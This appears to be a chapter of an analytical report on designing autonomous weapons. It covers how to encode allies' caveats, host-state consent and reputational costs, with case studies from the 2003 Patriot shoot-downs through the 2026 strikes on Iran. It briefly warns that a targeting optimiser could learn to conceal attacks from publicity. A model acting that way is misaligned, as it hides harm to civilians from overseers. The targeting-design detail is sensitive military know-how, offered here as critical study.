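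## Representing allies and host states

In the model by Zurek and colleagues, the scores for military advantage and civilian well-being leave out the allied states that make an attack possible and the host state, whose territory it hits. An ally may have troops near the target, own the runway the aircraft used or have supplied images of the target. The host state may have agreed to the strike, forbidden it or said nothing. A designer would have to add this information to the model.

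### What an ally's limits consist of

A force that fights alongside others has to keep track of at least five things about each ally.

| What the system needs | How a designer could store it | What can make the record wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Where the ally's forces are | Coordinates with a time, and replies to identification signals | Troops move, equipment fails, or the ally keeps a position secret |
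| National caveats | Rules on area, type of target, purpose and dates | Key words may have no agreed definition |
| Treaty duties | A list of duties for each state | States read the same treaty differently |
| Limits on shared intelligence and bases | A label on each image, report or base | Software drops the label when it combines data |
| National vetoes | The name of the officer and his or her answer for this target | The target changes after the officer has answered |

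Treaty duties differ even within NATO. All its members except the United States and Turkey have joined Additional Protocol I. A party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions may fight alongside a state that uses these weapons, but it may not expressly request their use when it has exclusive control over the choice of munition. A single list of banned weapons for the whole coalition would therefore not be enough. The system would also need data on which state owns the weapon and which state's officer requested it.

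Limits on the use of an ally's intelligence are easy to break by accident. Suppose the ally lets the force use its imagery of the grain warehouse only to target objects, but analysts work out from the imagery when the armed group's leader visits. If the force then times the strike to kill him, it breaks the limit. A filter that checked only the aim point would still pass the strike, because the aim point is a building.

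When software combines intelligence from several allies, the force should use the result only in ways that all of them allow. If one ally permits attacks on objects anywhere, and another permits attacks on any target within 20 kilometres of the border, the force may use the combined intelligence only against objects within 20 kilometres of the border. Each new contributor can reduce the permitted uses, sometimes to none. Labels recording these permissions stop working if engineers train a classifier on an ally's images, because nobody can then tell how much a later identification depended on those images.

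Each country in a coalition air campaign usually posts a senior officer to the operations centre who can refuse to let its aircraft, bases or intelligence contribute to a strike. In NATO practice, this national veto is called the "red card". Another ally may still attack the same target with its own means. Governments have sometimes gone further and kept a target off the alliance's list. After NATO's 1999 campaign over Kosovo, for example, the French president Jacques Chirac took credit for the bridges still standing in Belgrade. A system would have to distinguish a refusal that rules out a target from one that only rules out some ways of attacking it.

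### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Allied positions can be hard to establish, although they look like the simplest item in the table. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado over Kuwait on 22 March 2003 did not know that they were firing at an ally. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The battery's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

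The computer also counted a missing reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal as a sign of a hostile missile. The battery could send an encrypted query, but the Tornado did not answer, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery. The battery's crew did not know about the aircraft's fault or its identity.

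The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had emphasized reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system, and had included little about false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. They also lacked a wider view of the airspace because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through a nearby battery.

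The crew had followed the rules of engagement, which the British inquiry judged too weak to protect friendly aircraft. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, which the British inquiry lists as only one of eight contributory factors. The difference matters for preventing a repetition, because better rules of engagement also protect other aircraft whose transponders fail, which repairing a single transponder does not do.

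On 2 April, a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as Fox News' *CENTCOM* reported at the time. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries had mistaken his aircraft for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The public summary did not explain the misidentification. It took more than 20 months to appear, according to a *Washington Post* article in the AI Incident Database. In a third incident, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery's radar after the battery had targeted the jet, FlightGlobal reports.

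The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined all three incidents. It found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and that air-defence systems shared far less information than people often assumed. The Patriot's operation was largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack, but Iraq launched few missiles. Over 30 days, Patriots engaged nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

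Even a very small error rate matters when real targets are rare, as with the classifier used to find a few fighters in a town. If a system mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms and nine real ones over the campaign.

The Board sensibly recommended more operator oversight and control, but operators can correct the computer only if they have information it lacks. On 2 March 2026 local time, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reports that the US Congressional Research Service also lists the three aircraft as lost to friendly fire.

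Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky* cites *Wall Street Journal* sources who believed that a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot might have shot down all three American F-15s. Investigators were checking whether the identification system had worked, whether Kuwait knew the planned routes and whether the two sides could talk to each other. If the sources are right, a person made the decision this time, but the likely gaps in information are much the same as in 2003.

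### Responsibility for helping

Allies set caveats partly because they may be legally responsible for what others do with their help. Under Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state that aids or assists another state's unlawful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also have been unlawful had the assisting state committed it. The International Court of Justice treated Article 16 as a statement of customary law in 2007, although the articles are not a treaty.

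The Commission's commentary adds that the assisting state must intend its help to facilitate the unlawful act. Lawyers disagree about how much this adds to the requirement of knowledge. If a government must want the unlawful result, Article 16 will rarely apply to allies, who usually want only to win. It will apply much more often if knowing that the result is nearly certain is enough.

Newsmax's *Trump Denied Use of UK Bases for Iran Strike* (2026), citing *The Times*, reports that British officials feared the law makes no distinction between carrying out an unlawful strike and knowingly supporting one. This slightly overstates the rule, since Article 16 makes the assisting state responsible for its own contribution rather than for the attack itself, which remains the attacking state's responsibility.

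An autonomous weapon makes the knowledge condition harder to apply. An ally that lends a runway may not know which targets the weapon will select, and neither may the force that launches it. The ally could then argue that it did not know the circumstances of an unlawful strike. That argument would be weaker if the ally had seen tests in which the weapon often mistook homes for barracks. A cynical government might therefore prefer not to see the test results, but without them it could not tell whether the weapon could respect its caveats.

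A caveat may also cover only part of the legal risk. Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote to the British attorney general about whether American use of British bases might involve Britain in violations of the laws of war, which it treated as a separate question from whether the war itself was lawful. An attack launched from a base reserved for defensive missions could still kill far too many civilians, so a system would need separate entries for the mission's purpose and the ally's conditions on how the force fights.

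### British bases and the word "defensive"

Britain's permission for American strikes on Iran looks like a caveat that a programmer could encode. In February 2026, Prime Minister Keir Starmer refused to let the United States use the air bases at Fairford in England and Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, Newsmax reports. On 1 March, the day after the war began, he accepted an American request to use British bases for a "specific and limited defensive purpose". *PM statement on Iran* (2026) describes that purpose as destroying missiles in their depots or the launchers that fire them.

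On 20 March the government extended the permission to missile sites used against ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to the House of Commons Library's *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon’s mandate*. The Jerusalem Post's *Burnham approves use of British bases for US operations in Iran* reports that in July a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, approved the use of British bases for another round of American strikes, which he also classed as defensive.

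UK Defence Journal's *UK confirms limits on US strikes launched from British bases* quotes the armed forces minister, Al Carns, on the scope of the original agreement. As a rule, his description would look like this:

permitted if (the base is on the list) and (the target is a missile facility in Iran) and (the facility is involved in strikes on regional allies) and (the permission is current).

A computer could check the list of bases and the date. Intelligence staff could probably establish whether a site is a missile facility. It is much harder to decide whether the site is involved in strikes on regional allies, since a depot might supply launchers aimed at Bahrain one night and at an American warship the next. Starmer, as quoted by Human Rights Watch, also spoke of "the infrastructure that sits behind" the launchers, which could mean a storage tunnel or the factory that makes the fuel.

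The government has not defined "defensive operations" in a way that would settle such cases. When a parliamentarian asked for its definition in May, Carns only referred to the legal summary from March (Parallel Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s Use of Force Against Iran* treats the distinction between offensive and defensive action as central to the British legal position. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) doubts that the distinction is realistic in a theatre of war. *Use of Fairford for Strikes against Iran* (2026), from the campaign group Drone Wars, argues that the government's case gets harder to sustain as the set of targets grows.

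Iran rejects the distinction. Its foreign ministry called the July permission an act of aggression under UN General Assembly Resolution 3314, according to Xinhua's *Tehran condemns London's decision to allow U.S. use of British bases* (2026). The 1974 resolution covers a state that lets another use its territory for aggression against a third state. Iran's argument therefore works only if the American attacks were aggression, whereas Britain relies on the right to defend its allies in the region.

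Some of this vagueness is probably useful to the British government, which can widen or narrow the permission without admitting it has changed its mind. A machine-readable rule would force it to decide hard cases in advance. It would be easier to leave the word "defensive" out of the software and have a British officer approve each target, with the system storing only the officer's decision. This fits Carns's statement that Britain considers permissions case by case, but it can't work for a weapon that selects its targets after take-off.

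### Consent to an attack on a state's own soil

A system needs to record a host state's consent separately for the use of its bases, passage through its airspace and the use of force on its territory. Lending a base does not imply consent to attacks on the state's own territory, and a government might invite a strike on an armed group within its borders but refuse to let the aircraft take off from its runways.

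Under Article 20 of the Commission's articles, force used on a host state's territory does not violate its sovereignty if the state has validly consented and the force stays within the limits of that consent. Consent does not change the duties under IHL, so the partner state could not authorise an attack on the clinic.

A host state's consent has to come from someone who can speak for the state, normally its government, and not from a provincial governor or a colonel. Sometimes the branches of a state disagree. On 3 January 2020, an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani near Baghdad airport. Two days later, Iraq's parliament passed a non-binding resolution to remove foreign troops, with the caretaker prime minister's support, but the United States kept troops in Iraq. A program that stored Iraq's consent as a single value would have had to rely on either the earlier written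 invitation or the vote.

A host state can also withdraw consent without a formal notice. In 1998, Ugandan troops were in the Democratic Republic of the Congo with the government's agreement, and the two states later disputed when that agreement had ended. In its 2005 judgment, the International Court of Justice held that Congo needed no particular formality to withdraw consent, and that the consent had in any case been limited in place and purpose. President Laurent-Désiré Kabila had made an ambiguous statement on 28 July 1998. The Court found that Congo had withdrawn any consent by 8 August at the latest, but even with years to study the record, it did not give an exact date.

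Some governments consent in private and object in public. Pakistan condemned American drone strikes for years. But according to a 2008 US diplomatic cable published by WikiLeaks, Prime Minister Yousaf Raza Gilani told American officials that he did not mind if the strikes hit the right people, and that he would protest the strikes in parliament and then ignore them. A database that relied on official statements would have recorded a refusal, even though the officials who spoke with Gilani had reason to record consent, based on evidence they could hardly have shown to a court.

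Outward signs of permission are no better as a substitute. Before the 2026 war, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the smaller Gulf monarchies and Turkey publicly opposed the use of their territory or airspace for strikes on Iran. *West Asian Allies Reject Use of Territory for US Strikes on Iran*, published by the Hezbollah-linked outlet Al-Ahed News and based on *Newsweek* reporting, also mentions satellite images of American aircraft gathering at bases in Jordan and Saudi Arabia. The aircraft might have been there under a secret agreement or to defend the host, so software could only guess at permission from their presence.

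Some states claim they may attack without the host's consent if the host is "unwilling or unable" to deal with a threat from its territory. The United States made this argument in a letter to the UN in September 2014, when it began bombing Islamic State in Syria. Turkey, Canada and Australia later made similar claims, but most states have not endorsed the argument. Supporters say the right of self-defence would mean little if an armed group could escape it by crossing a border. Critics reply that the UN Charter contains no such exception, that the attacking state judges its own case, and that powerful states will use the claim against weak ones.

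The legal scholar Ashley Deeks proposed in 2012 that a state relying on the "unwilling or unable" doctrine should first seek the host's consent or ask it to act, allow it reasonable time, and assess the host's capacity and its control over the area. Software could record whether officials had taken those steps, but it could not settle whether the doctrine is law or whether a government negotiating with an armed group is unwilling to stop it. A designer who lets the system change a host's status from "no consent" to "unwilling or unable" by itself is letting a machine decide that one state may use force in another.

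### Salala, 2011

On the night of 25–26 November 2011, American aircraft supporting a ground patrol in Afghanistan attacked two Pakistani border posts at Salala and killed 24 Pakistani soldiers. The American investigation, led by Brigadier General Stephen Clark, found that the patrol had come under fire and that the aircraft had acted in self-defence. It also found serious failures of coordination.

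The coalition did not have the two posts on its maps. When American officers asked a Pakistani liaison officer whether his army had troops in the area, they gave him only a general location because they did not trust Pakistan with the exact one. A misconfigured map overlay then put that location about 14 kilometres from the fighting. The answer that no Pakistani troops were there appeared to clear the attack, but it was about the wrong place.

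Pakistan's army rejected the findings. It denied that its troops had fired first and said the coalition knew where the Pakistani posts were. It also said the attack continued after Pakistani officers warned the coalition that it was hitting their men.

Pakistan closed its roads to NATO supplies within hours. It ordered the United States to leave Shamsi, an airfield that American drones had used, and stayed away from an international conference on Afghanistan. The roads remained closed for seven months. US Defense Secretary Leon Panetta told Congress that the alternative routes cost about $100 million more a month. Pakistan reopened the roads on 3 July 2012, after Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said that the United States was sorry for the losses.

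A targeting system would have needed the correct positions of the posts, but Pakistan had its own reasons not to trust the coalition with that information. The system would also have needed to represent Pakistan both as the state whose troops were at Salala and as the state that controlled the supply roads. A model that included only the danger to the patrol would have left out the consequences of losing those roads.

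### Doha, 2025

On 9 September 2025, Israel attacked a residential building in Doha, Qatar, where Hamas leaders were discussing an American ceasefire proposal for Gaza. The strike killed a Qatari security officer and five people connected with Hamas. Hamas said its senior negotiators had survived.

Qatar had not consented to the attack. It had hosted Hamas's political office for more than a decade, by its own account at the request of the United States, and was mediating between the two sides. Its prime minister called the attack state terrorism. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, replied that Israel would act if Qatar did not expel the Hamas leaders or bring them to justice. His argument resembles the claim that a host state is unwilling to act against a threat, but that claim is hard to apply to a government that was hosting the targets for talks Israel had joined.

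Qatar also hosts Al Udeid, the largest American base in the Middle East. The White House said it had told Qatar of the coming attack, but Qatar said the call came only after the explosions had begun. President Donald Trump criticised the strike, and the United States joined a Security Council statement that condemned it without naming Israel. On 29 September, Netanyahu called the Qatari prime minister from the White House to apologise for the officer's death and the violation of Qatar's sovereignty. Trump signed an order that day stating that the United States would treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to American security.

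Everyone involved in this strike knew that Qatar had not agreed to it, so a better database would not have prevented it. The missing consent would have affected a targeting system's decision only if its designers had made it a bar to the attack. The case also shows why a list of affected states must include more than the host state. The United States neither carried out the strike nor lost anyone in it, but it had a base in Qatar and a proposal under consideration. Within three weeks it had taken on a new commitment, in addition to any wider political damage.

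### What a system can store

Where the host is willing to put its consent in writing, the record can be fairly simple. For the grain warehouse it might contain:

- the official at the partner state's defence ministry who gave the answer;
- the target, the type of weapon and any conditions, such as a night strike only;
- the times at which the permission starts and expires;
- its status, which could be granted, refused, withdrawn, pending or unknown;
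- the time at which the force last confirmed it.

Only "granted" would allow the strike. Like a commander's advance approval, the permission needs an expiry time in case the weapon loses contact. It should expire before the ministry is likely to change its mind. A short limit will waste some missions, but that seems better than an attack the host has already forbidden.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a more elaborate version for coalitions. Two allied systems would share a machine-readable contract that records each state's caveats. Before either system acted, a component on its side would check the action against the same version of the contract, and it would record any breach against the responsible state. For selected types of attack, every designated officer would have to approve before the force could fire, the reverse of a red-card veto. A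 system without a radio link would lose its authority outside preset limits on area, time and target type.

This would suit the partner state's rule about strikes within 500 metres of a medical facility. It would help less with the word "defensive", because someone would still have to write a clause for it. The proposal is also untested in combat. Its worked military example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

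Any such contract depends on a partner that wants a record, and the leaked cable suggests Gilani would not have wanted one. The force could keep the agreement out of the software and enter only that a named senior official had confirmed the host's permission was valid until a given hour. That would keep the agreement secret, but a weapons reviewer could no longer check whether the strike stayed within the host's limits. An official could also enter "confirmed" when the host had merely failed to object.

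Sharing allied positions raises a similar problem. A file with the location of every allied patrol would be valuable to an enemy who captured the weapon carrying it. The ally could instead keep the file and answer only whether a proposed aim point is clear. But each question would reveal to the ally where the force planned to attack, which is what the American officers at Salala wanted to hide from Pakistan. With enough questions, the force could also work out the ally's positions. Some exposure is unavoidable, so the two states have to decide which of them will bear it.

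Allies would also have to trust each other's software. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that allies could agree on a shared set of rules and each connect their own AI models to it, rather than all use identical models, so that no ally depended on a single opaque supplier. This would make it easier to replace a model that an ally distrusts. But the same rule can produce opposite answers when models classify a target differently. If one country's model identifies a building as a clinic and another's identifies it as a depot, a shared rule against attacking clinics will rule out the strike only for the first. The allies would need a further rule for such conflicts, and the cautious one would be to hold fire.

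Little public evidence shows how far allies would trust such systems. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg argued in 2020 that AI could strain alliances, partly because members may be reluctant to share data and would have less time to agree on decisions. The more recent designs are proposals and don't measure what officers from different countries would do when an ally's system recommended a target.

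The Patriot inquiries are older but more concrete. British aircrews depended on an American system that had overly broad classification criteria and operators who had learned to trust it. General confidence in the United States, or in the Patriot's good record against missiles, would not have revealed either problem. An ally today would learn more by asking how often the system mistakes a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder for an enemy.

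## Accounting for reputational costs

A reputational cost is a later loss of support, cooperation or credibility that results from how others judge an attack. The coalition incurred one when Pakistan closed its roads to coalition supplies after the attack at Salala. This cost is separate from the harm itself, which occurs whether or not anyone hears about the attack. A strike that kills five people has a reputational cost only if people hear about it, blame the attacker and then act differently.

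### Four audiences

| Audience | What it can withdraw | After the invented strike near the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Local population | Information, and tolerance of the force's presence | Families stop reporting where the armed group stores ammunition |
| Home public | Votes, and support for the war | Voters in the attacker's country turn against the mission |
| Allied publics | Support for their own governments' help | Voters in the state that supplied the imagery want it to stop |
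| States and courts | Bases, arms, intelligence and diplomatic support | The partner state's ministry refuses the next request |

These audiences can react to the same attack in opposite ways, and disapproval doesn't always have consequences for the attacker. In 2014, the Pew Research Center found that more people opposed than supported American drone strikes in 39 of 44 countries, while about half of Americans approved. Germany was among the 39, but it kept hosting the American base at Ramstein, which relayed signals for the drones.

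Courts sometimes restrict military support that governments would rather continue. In February 2024, a Dutch appeal court ordered the Netherlands to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel because of the risk that the aircraft would be used in serious violations of IHL. The Dutch Supreme Court set that order aside in October 2025 but told the government to reassess the export licence. An ally's contribution to a campaign can therefore depend on a lawsuit that continues after the campaign ends.

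### Civilian deaths and later attacks

The best measurements concern the local population. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) matched Afghan districts with similar past trends in violence and compared later violence after international forces harmed civilians in some of them. It estimated that a typical incident of this kind led to six additional violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks.

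The matching matters because forces tend to harm civilians where fighting is already getting worse, so violence might have risen there anyway. Matching cannot rule out causes that past trends did not reflect, such as the arrival of a new insurgent commander.

The rise was local and took weeks to develop, a pattern the researchers interpreted as revenge. They found no sign that civilian casualties elsewhere, such as from a stray air strike in another district, had the same effect. People may have responded more to what they saw or heard from relatives than to the news.

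PRI (2013) reported that the study covered 4,000 civilian casualties and 25,000 clashes, and that each incident led to six more clashes on average. A designer could easily misuse this number by multiplying it by the number of people killed, but it applies to a typical incident, not to each death. It also applies only to Afghanistan, since the same paper found no similar reaction in Iraq.

Two of the researchers, Condra and Shapiro, studied Iraq again in a 2012 paper, this time comparing one week with the next. They found that insurgent attacks increased after Coalition forces killed civilians and decreased after insurgents did. *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties* (Shapiro 2014) summarises the finding for a general audience. The two papers' results may be compatible, because in the earlier paper they were looking for a reaction that lasted several weeks. But a designer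 who had read only one of the papers would have built a different model from one who had read both.

Informing may explain part of the short-term effect. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, Shaver and Shapiro used declassified records of tips to Coalition forces in Iraq. Tips fell after government forces accidentally killed civilians and rose after insurgents killed them. With fewer tips, a force finds fewer weapons and fighters, so attacks can increase even if nobody has joined the insurgency.

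People have not always judged both sides of a war by the same standard. Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013) surveyed more than 2,700 men in Pashtun areas of Afghanistan. Men harmed by international forces supported those forces less and the Taliban more, but harm from the Taliban did not increase support for the international forces.

Vietnam provides a stronger research design because chance influenced where bombs fell. The US military used a computer program that gave each South Vietnamese hamlet a security score and rounded it to a whole grade, and the military was more likely to bomb hamlets with worse grades. Dell and Querubin (2018) compared hamlets whose scores lay just above and just below the rounding points, so they were nearly identical except for the grade, and found that bombing increased communist military and political activity.

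Lyall (2009) found the opposite in Chechnya. He matched villages that Russian artillery had shelled with similar villages it had not, and found that insurgent attacks fell by 24 per cent in the shelled villages relative to the others. Fear or flight might explain this. In a model fitted to these data, the local population's reaction would count in favour of shelling a village.

### Public opinion on autonomous weapons

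People at home also react to civilian deaths. In four survey experiments in the United States and Britain, support for military action fell as the number of foreign civilian deaths in the scenario rose. It is less clear whether people would react differently to deaths caused by an autonomous weapon.

An early American survey found that about 55 per cent of people opposed fully autonomous weapons and 26 per cent supported them. Opposition was highest among active-duty troops, according to Carpenter (2013) in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, objected that such surveys asked about the weapons without any context. He ran two survey experiments that varied the context. Americans were more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much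 more willing to use them if this would protect US troops.

Support also depended on how the question was worded. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports a later talk in which Horowitz said people were more supportive when asked about costs and benefits than when asked about morality, even if they had been told the weapons would be less effective than human forces.

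*How not to measure the public conscience* (Carpenter, 2016) criticised Horowitz's 2016 experiments. The dispute was partly about law, because campaigners argue that autonomous weapons offend the "public conscience", a phrase from a treaty clause that protects people in situations no specific rule covers. Horowitz's approach seems more useful for estimating reputational costs, since voters would judge an actual strike in the middle of a war. But his participants judged a policy, and a government would also need to know how voters would react to photographs of the people killed.

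The most relevant newer experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023), varied what it told Americans about the risk of accidents, who would be responsible for them, and the dignity of the victims. Attitudes depended heavily on whether people thought the autonomous weapon was more prone to error than one under human control. Concern about dignity had a weaker effect. If that is right, support could fall quickly after a well-publicised accident, although the experiment could not test this directly.

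Using a machine does not seem to remove blame from people. In a survey experiment, Walsh (2015) found that participants still held political and military leaders responsible when an autonomous weapon killed civilians, but also blamed its designers and programmers. Malle and colleagues (2019) asked participants about a missile strike that could prevent a terrorist attack but might kill a child. More than 80 per cent of those willing to judge a machine thought the missile should be launched, whether the decision belonged to a human pilot, an AI system or an autonomous drone. But they blamed the pilot and the machines differently, apparently because they were less ready to see a machine as part of a chain of command that could justify its actions.

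These studies all measure reactions to invented cases, mostly among Americans. No comparable study has measured votes, protests or recruitment after a real attack in which people knew a machine had chosen the target. A designer therefore has no good basis for deciding whether to add a reputational penalty when the weapon is autonomous.

### The World Central Kitchen strike

On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli drones attacked three vehicles of the food charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza. They killed Saifeddin Issam Ayad Abutaha, a Palestinian; Zomi Frankcom, an Australian; Damian Soból, a Pole; Jacob Flickinger, an American-Canadian; and three British security staff, John Chapman, James Henderson and James Kirby. The fullest public account is the *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (DFAT, 2024), which Mark Binskin, a former head of the Australian armed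 forces, wrote for his government.

The charity had given the Israeli military its planned route, descriptions of its vehicles and photographs of its staff, but this information never reached the brigade or the drone operators. When a locally hired guard fired into the air from one of the aid trucks, brigade officers concluded that Hamas had hijacked the convoy. The charity's security staff were supposed to be unarmed, and Binskin could not establish why some of the local guards had guns. The drone operators could not see the logos on the vehicles' roofs in the dark, and one of them wrongly thought a charity worker had put a gun in a vehicle.

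Brigade officers asked to attack the escort vehicles outside a warehouse. Higher command refused because the aid trucks were too close, and the division commander forbade further strikes around humanitarian convoys that night. Once the charity's vehicles had driven away, the brigade decided it could attack them. Drones hit the three vehicles within about four minutes, as survivors moved from one to the next. The armed guards had left in another car, which the drones followed but did not attack.

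The military's inquiry took less than 72 hours. It found that the force had mistaken the aid workers for Hamas operatives, and had broken the rules of engagement by firing on the second and third vehicles without identifying the occupants again before each strike. Binskin attributed six of the seven deaths to that violation. He concluded that the attack was not knowingly directed at the charity, though its founder, José Andrés, had said the drones targeted the convoy "systematically, car by car". The chief of staff dismissed two officers and formally reprimanded three more senior ones.

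A reputational term in the targeting software would probably not have helped, because the officers thought they were attacking Hamas and an estimate based on that belief would have predicted little outcry. The division commander's order addressed the danger more directly, but a machine could have repeated the brigade's mistake if its designers had defined "around humanitarian convoys" as a distance from the aid trucks. The restriction would then have stopped covering the escort vehicles once they drove away from the trucks.

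Britain summoned the Israeli ambassador the next day, and Australia appointed Binskin within a week. On 4 April, President Joe Biden told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that American policy on Gaza would depend on what Israel did to protect civilians and aid workers. Hours later, Israel said it would open another crossing and the port of Ashdod for aid. But the United States continued its military support, and on 24 April Biden signed a law providing billions of dollars more. World Central Kitchen and other aid agencies suspended their work in Gaza, according to the BBC, and the charity resumed on 29 April.

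The World Central Kitchen case caused another diplomatic dispute more than two years later. On 19 August 2026, the Israeli military announced that it had found no "reasonable suspicion of criminal misconduct" and would not open a criminal investigation, according to Khaleej Times' *Israel opens criminal probes over killings of Hind Rajab, Gaza rescue workers* (2026). Britain, Australia and Canada called the decision "shameful" in the FCDO's *Joint statement* (2026). Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Israel slammed for closing probe into killing of seven World Central Kitchen* (2026) reports that Poland and Australia summoned Israel's ambassadors.

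Later that month, Australian television published an interview with Nochi Mendel, one of the two dismissed officers, who said he was not sorry for what he had done. According to *Israeli commander shows no remorse for Gaza strikes* (Abushamala, 2026), the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, has demanded an independent investigation.

### Why the cost is hard to model

In principle, a designer could calculate, for each audience,

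expected cost = chance that it learns of the attack × chance that it blames the attacker × value of what it then withdraws,

and add up the results. But each term is difficult to estimate.

The effects take a long time to appear. The Afghan study measured them over six weeks, while the dispute over the World Central Kitchen strike resumed after 28 months. A system that recorded the strike's outcome in May 2024 would have missed the summoning of ambassadors in 2026. Waiting until 2026 to record it would have left the system without that information for most of the war.

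The cost also depends on what the attacker does afterwards. Israel's early admission and dismissals may have limited the damage in 2024, but closing the case renewed it. Pakistan reopened its roads only after the United States said it was sorry, and Netanyahu apologised to Qatar within three weeks of the Doha strike. Software that evaluates a strike beforehand would have to predict how the attacker's government will behave afterwards, possibly after an election.

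Analysts often cannot tell which attack caused a particular loss. In September 2024, for example, Britain suspended about 30 of its 350 arms export licences for Israel. The strike on three British citizens may have influenced the political mood, but the government cited the treatment of detainees and access for aid. An analyst could defensibly attribute all, some or none of the suspension to the strike.

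Researchers can estimate an average local reaction from thousands of clashes, but very few strikes have killed citizens of several friendly states at once. The strikes people remember are a biased sample because they became known through the outcry they caused. A model trained on them would tend to overestimate the reaction to an ordinary strike.

The resulting range can be too wide to use. Suppose the chance that the home public learns of a strike is between 10 and 90 per cent, and that the reputational loss if it does is between 1 and 20 on an invented scale. The expected loss is then between 0.1 and 18, so the highest estimate would be 180 times the lowest even if it were certain whom the public would blame.

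### Filmed deaths and unseen deaths

A reputational term creates a moral problem that better data would not solve, because it gives more weight to deaths that the world is more likely to see. Suppose two strikes would each kill three civilians, and the attacker's reputational loss would be 20 for either strike if it became known. The expected loss is 18 for a strike in a city full of phones, where the chance of publicity is 90 per cent, and 2 for a strike in a remote valley, where the chance is 10 per cent. The people in the valley have the same claim not to be killed, but the reputational term would give their deaths one ninth of the weight.

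The war in Gaza shows how unequal attention can be. Human Rights Watch (2024) documented at least eight strikes on aid convoys and premises whose coordinates the organisations had given to the Israeli authorities. More than 250 aid workers were killed between the start of the war and May 2024. Most were Palestinians, and few of their deaths led a foreign government to summon an ambassador. A model that learned from these reactions might treat a foreign passport as a reason to hold fire, a distinction between civilians that the law does not make.

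What people believe about an attack can also depend on whether footage exists. In March 2025, Israeli troops killed 15 rescue workers and other personnel near Rafah. The military first said that their vehicles had approached suspiciously without headlights or emergency signals. It changed its account after a phone video showed the vehicles' emergency lights flashing, according to Outlook India's *Israel Opens Criminal Probes Into Hind Rajab, Palestinian Medic Killings* (2026). Without the video, a system tracking the reaction might have recorded little reputational damage to the force from this attack.

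A reputational term could even reward concealment. A planner could reduce the expected reputational cost by choosing a less dangerous weapon, but also by attacking while the mobile network was down or keeping journalists out of the area. The formula counts all of these as improvements because it measures only the consequences for the attacker. A capable optimiser that could choose the time of attack might end up concealing attacks in this way without anyone having intended it.

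Commanders probably already think this way, and fear of publicity has probably saved lives. Deaths that become public may lead to new rules that also protect people whose deaths would not have been noticed. After the World Central Kitchen strike, the Israeli military told Binskin that it had changed how it approved strikes and coordinated with aid organisations. But these were general changes to procedure, and they did not require anyone to judge before each attack how likely the victims were to receive media coverage.

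### Reputation as a brake

A more careful proposal would let reputation count only against an attack. The system would first apply the legal tests without considering reputation. Concern about publicity could then stop a lawful strike but never make an unlawful one acceptable. This works if the force has only one target and one way of attacking it, because considering reputation then either changes nothing or spares the people nearby.

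A rule that reputation may only be used to reject attacks can still increase the number of deaths when there are two possible targets. Suppose the force could destroy an ammunition store in a town, killing three civilians, or an equally valuable store in a remote village, killing four. The duty to choose the less harmful of two similar targets rules out the village. But if the system rejects the town because the strike would be filmed, and only then compares the remaining options, the village passes because it is the only target left, and four civilians die instead of three.

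Designers can prevent this by applying the reputational test last. The lesser-harm rule would then exclude the store in the village, concern about publicity would exclude the one in the town, and the force would attack neither. More generally, the reputational term should be able to cancel the selected attack, but not replace it with one that is worse for civilians.

Holding fire can also harm people. If the armed group will use the ammunition in the town to fire rockets at another town that night, cancelling the strike endangers families in the second town. A commander may still reasonably cancel it because the expected harm near the ammunition store is too great, but it is much harder to justify leaving those families in danger because someone near the store could film the strike.

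Reputation can also count in favour of an attack. Leaders often worry that they will lose credibility if they do not respond to an attack on their forces, and a force could take the Chechen result as a reason to treat fear among villagers as a benefit. Designers would therefore have to prevent the reputational cost term from falling below zero. This limit fits Zając's reading of the proportionality rule, which does not count effects on reputation as military advantage.

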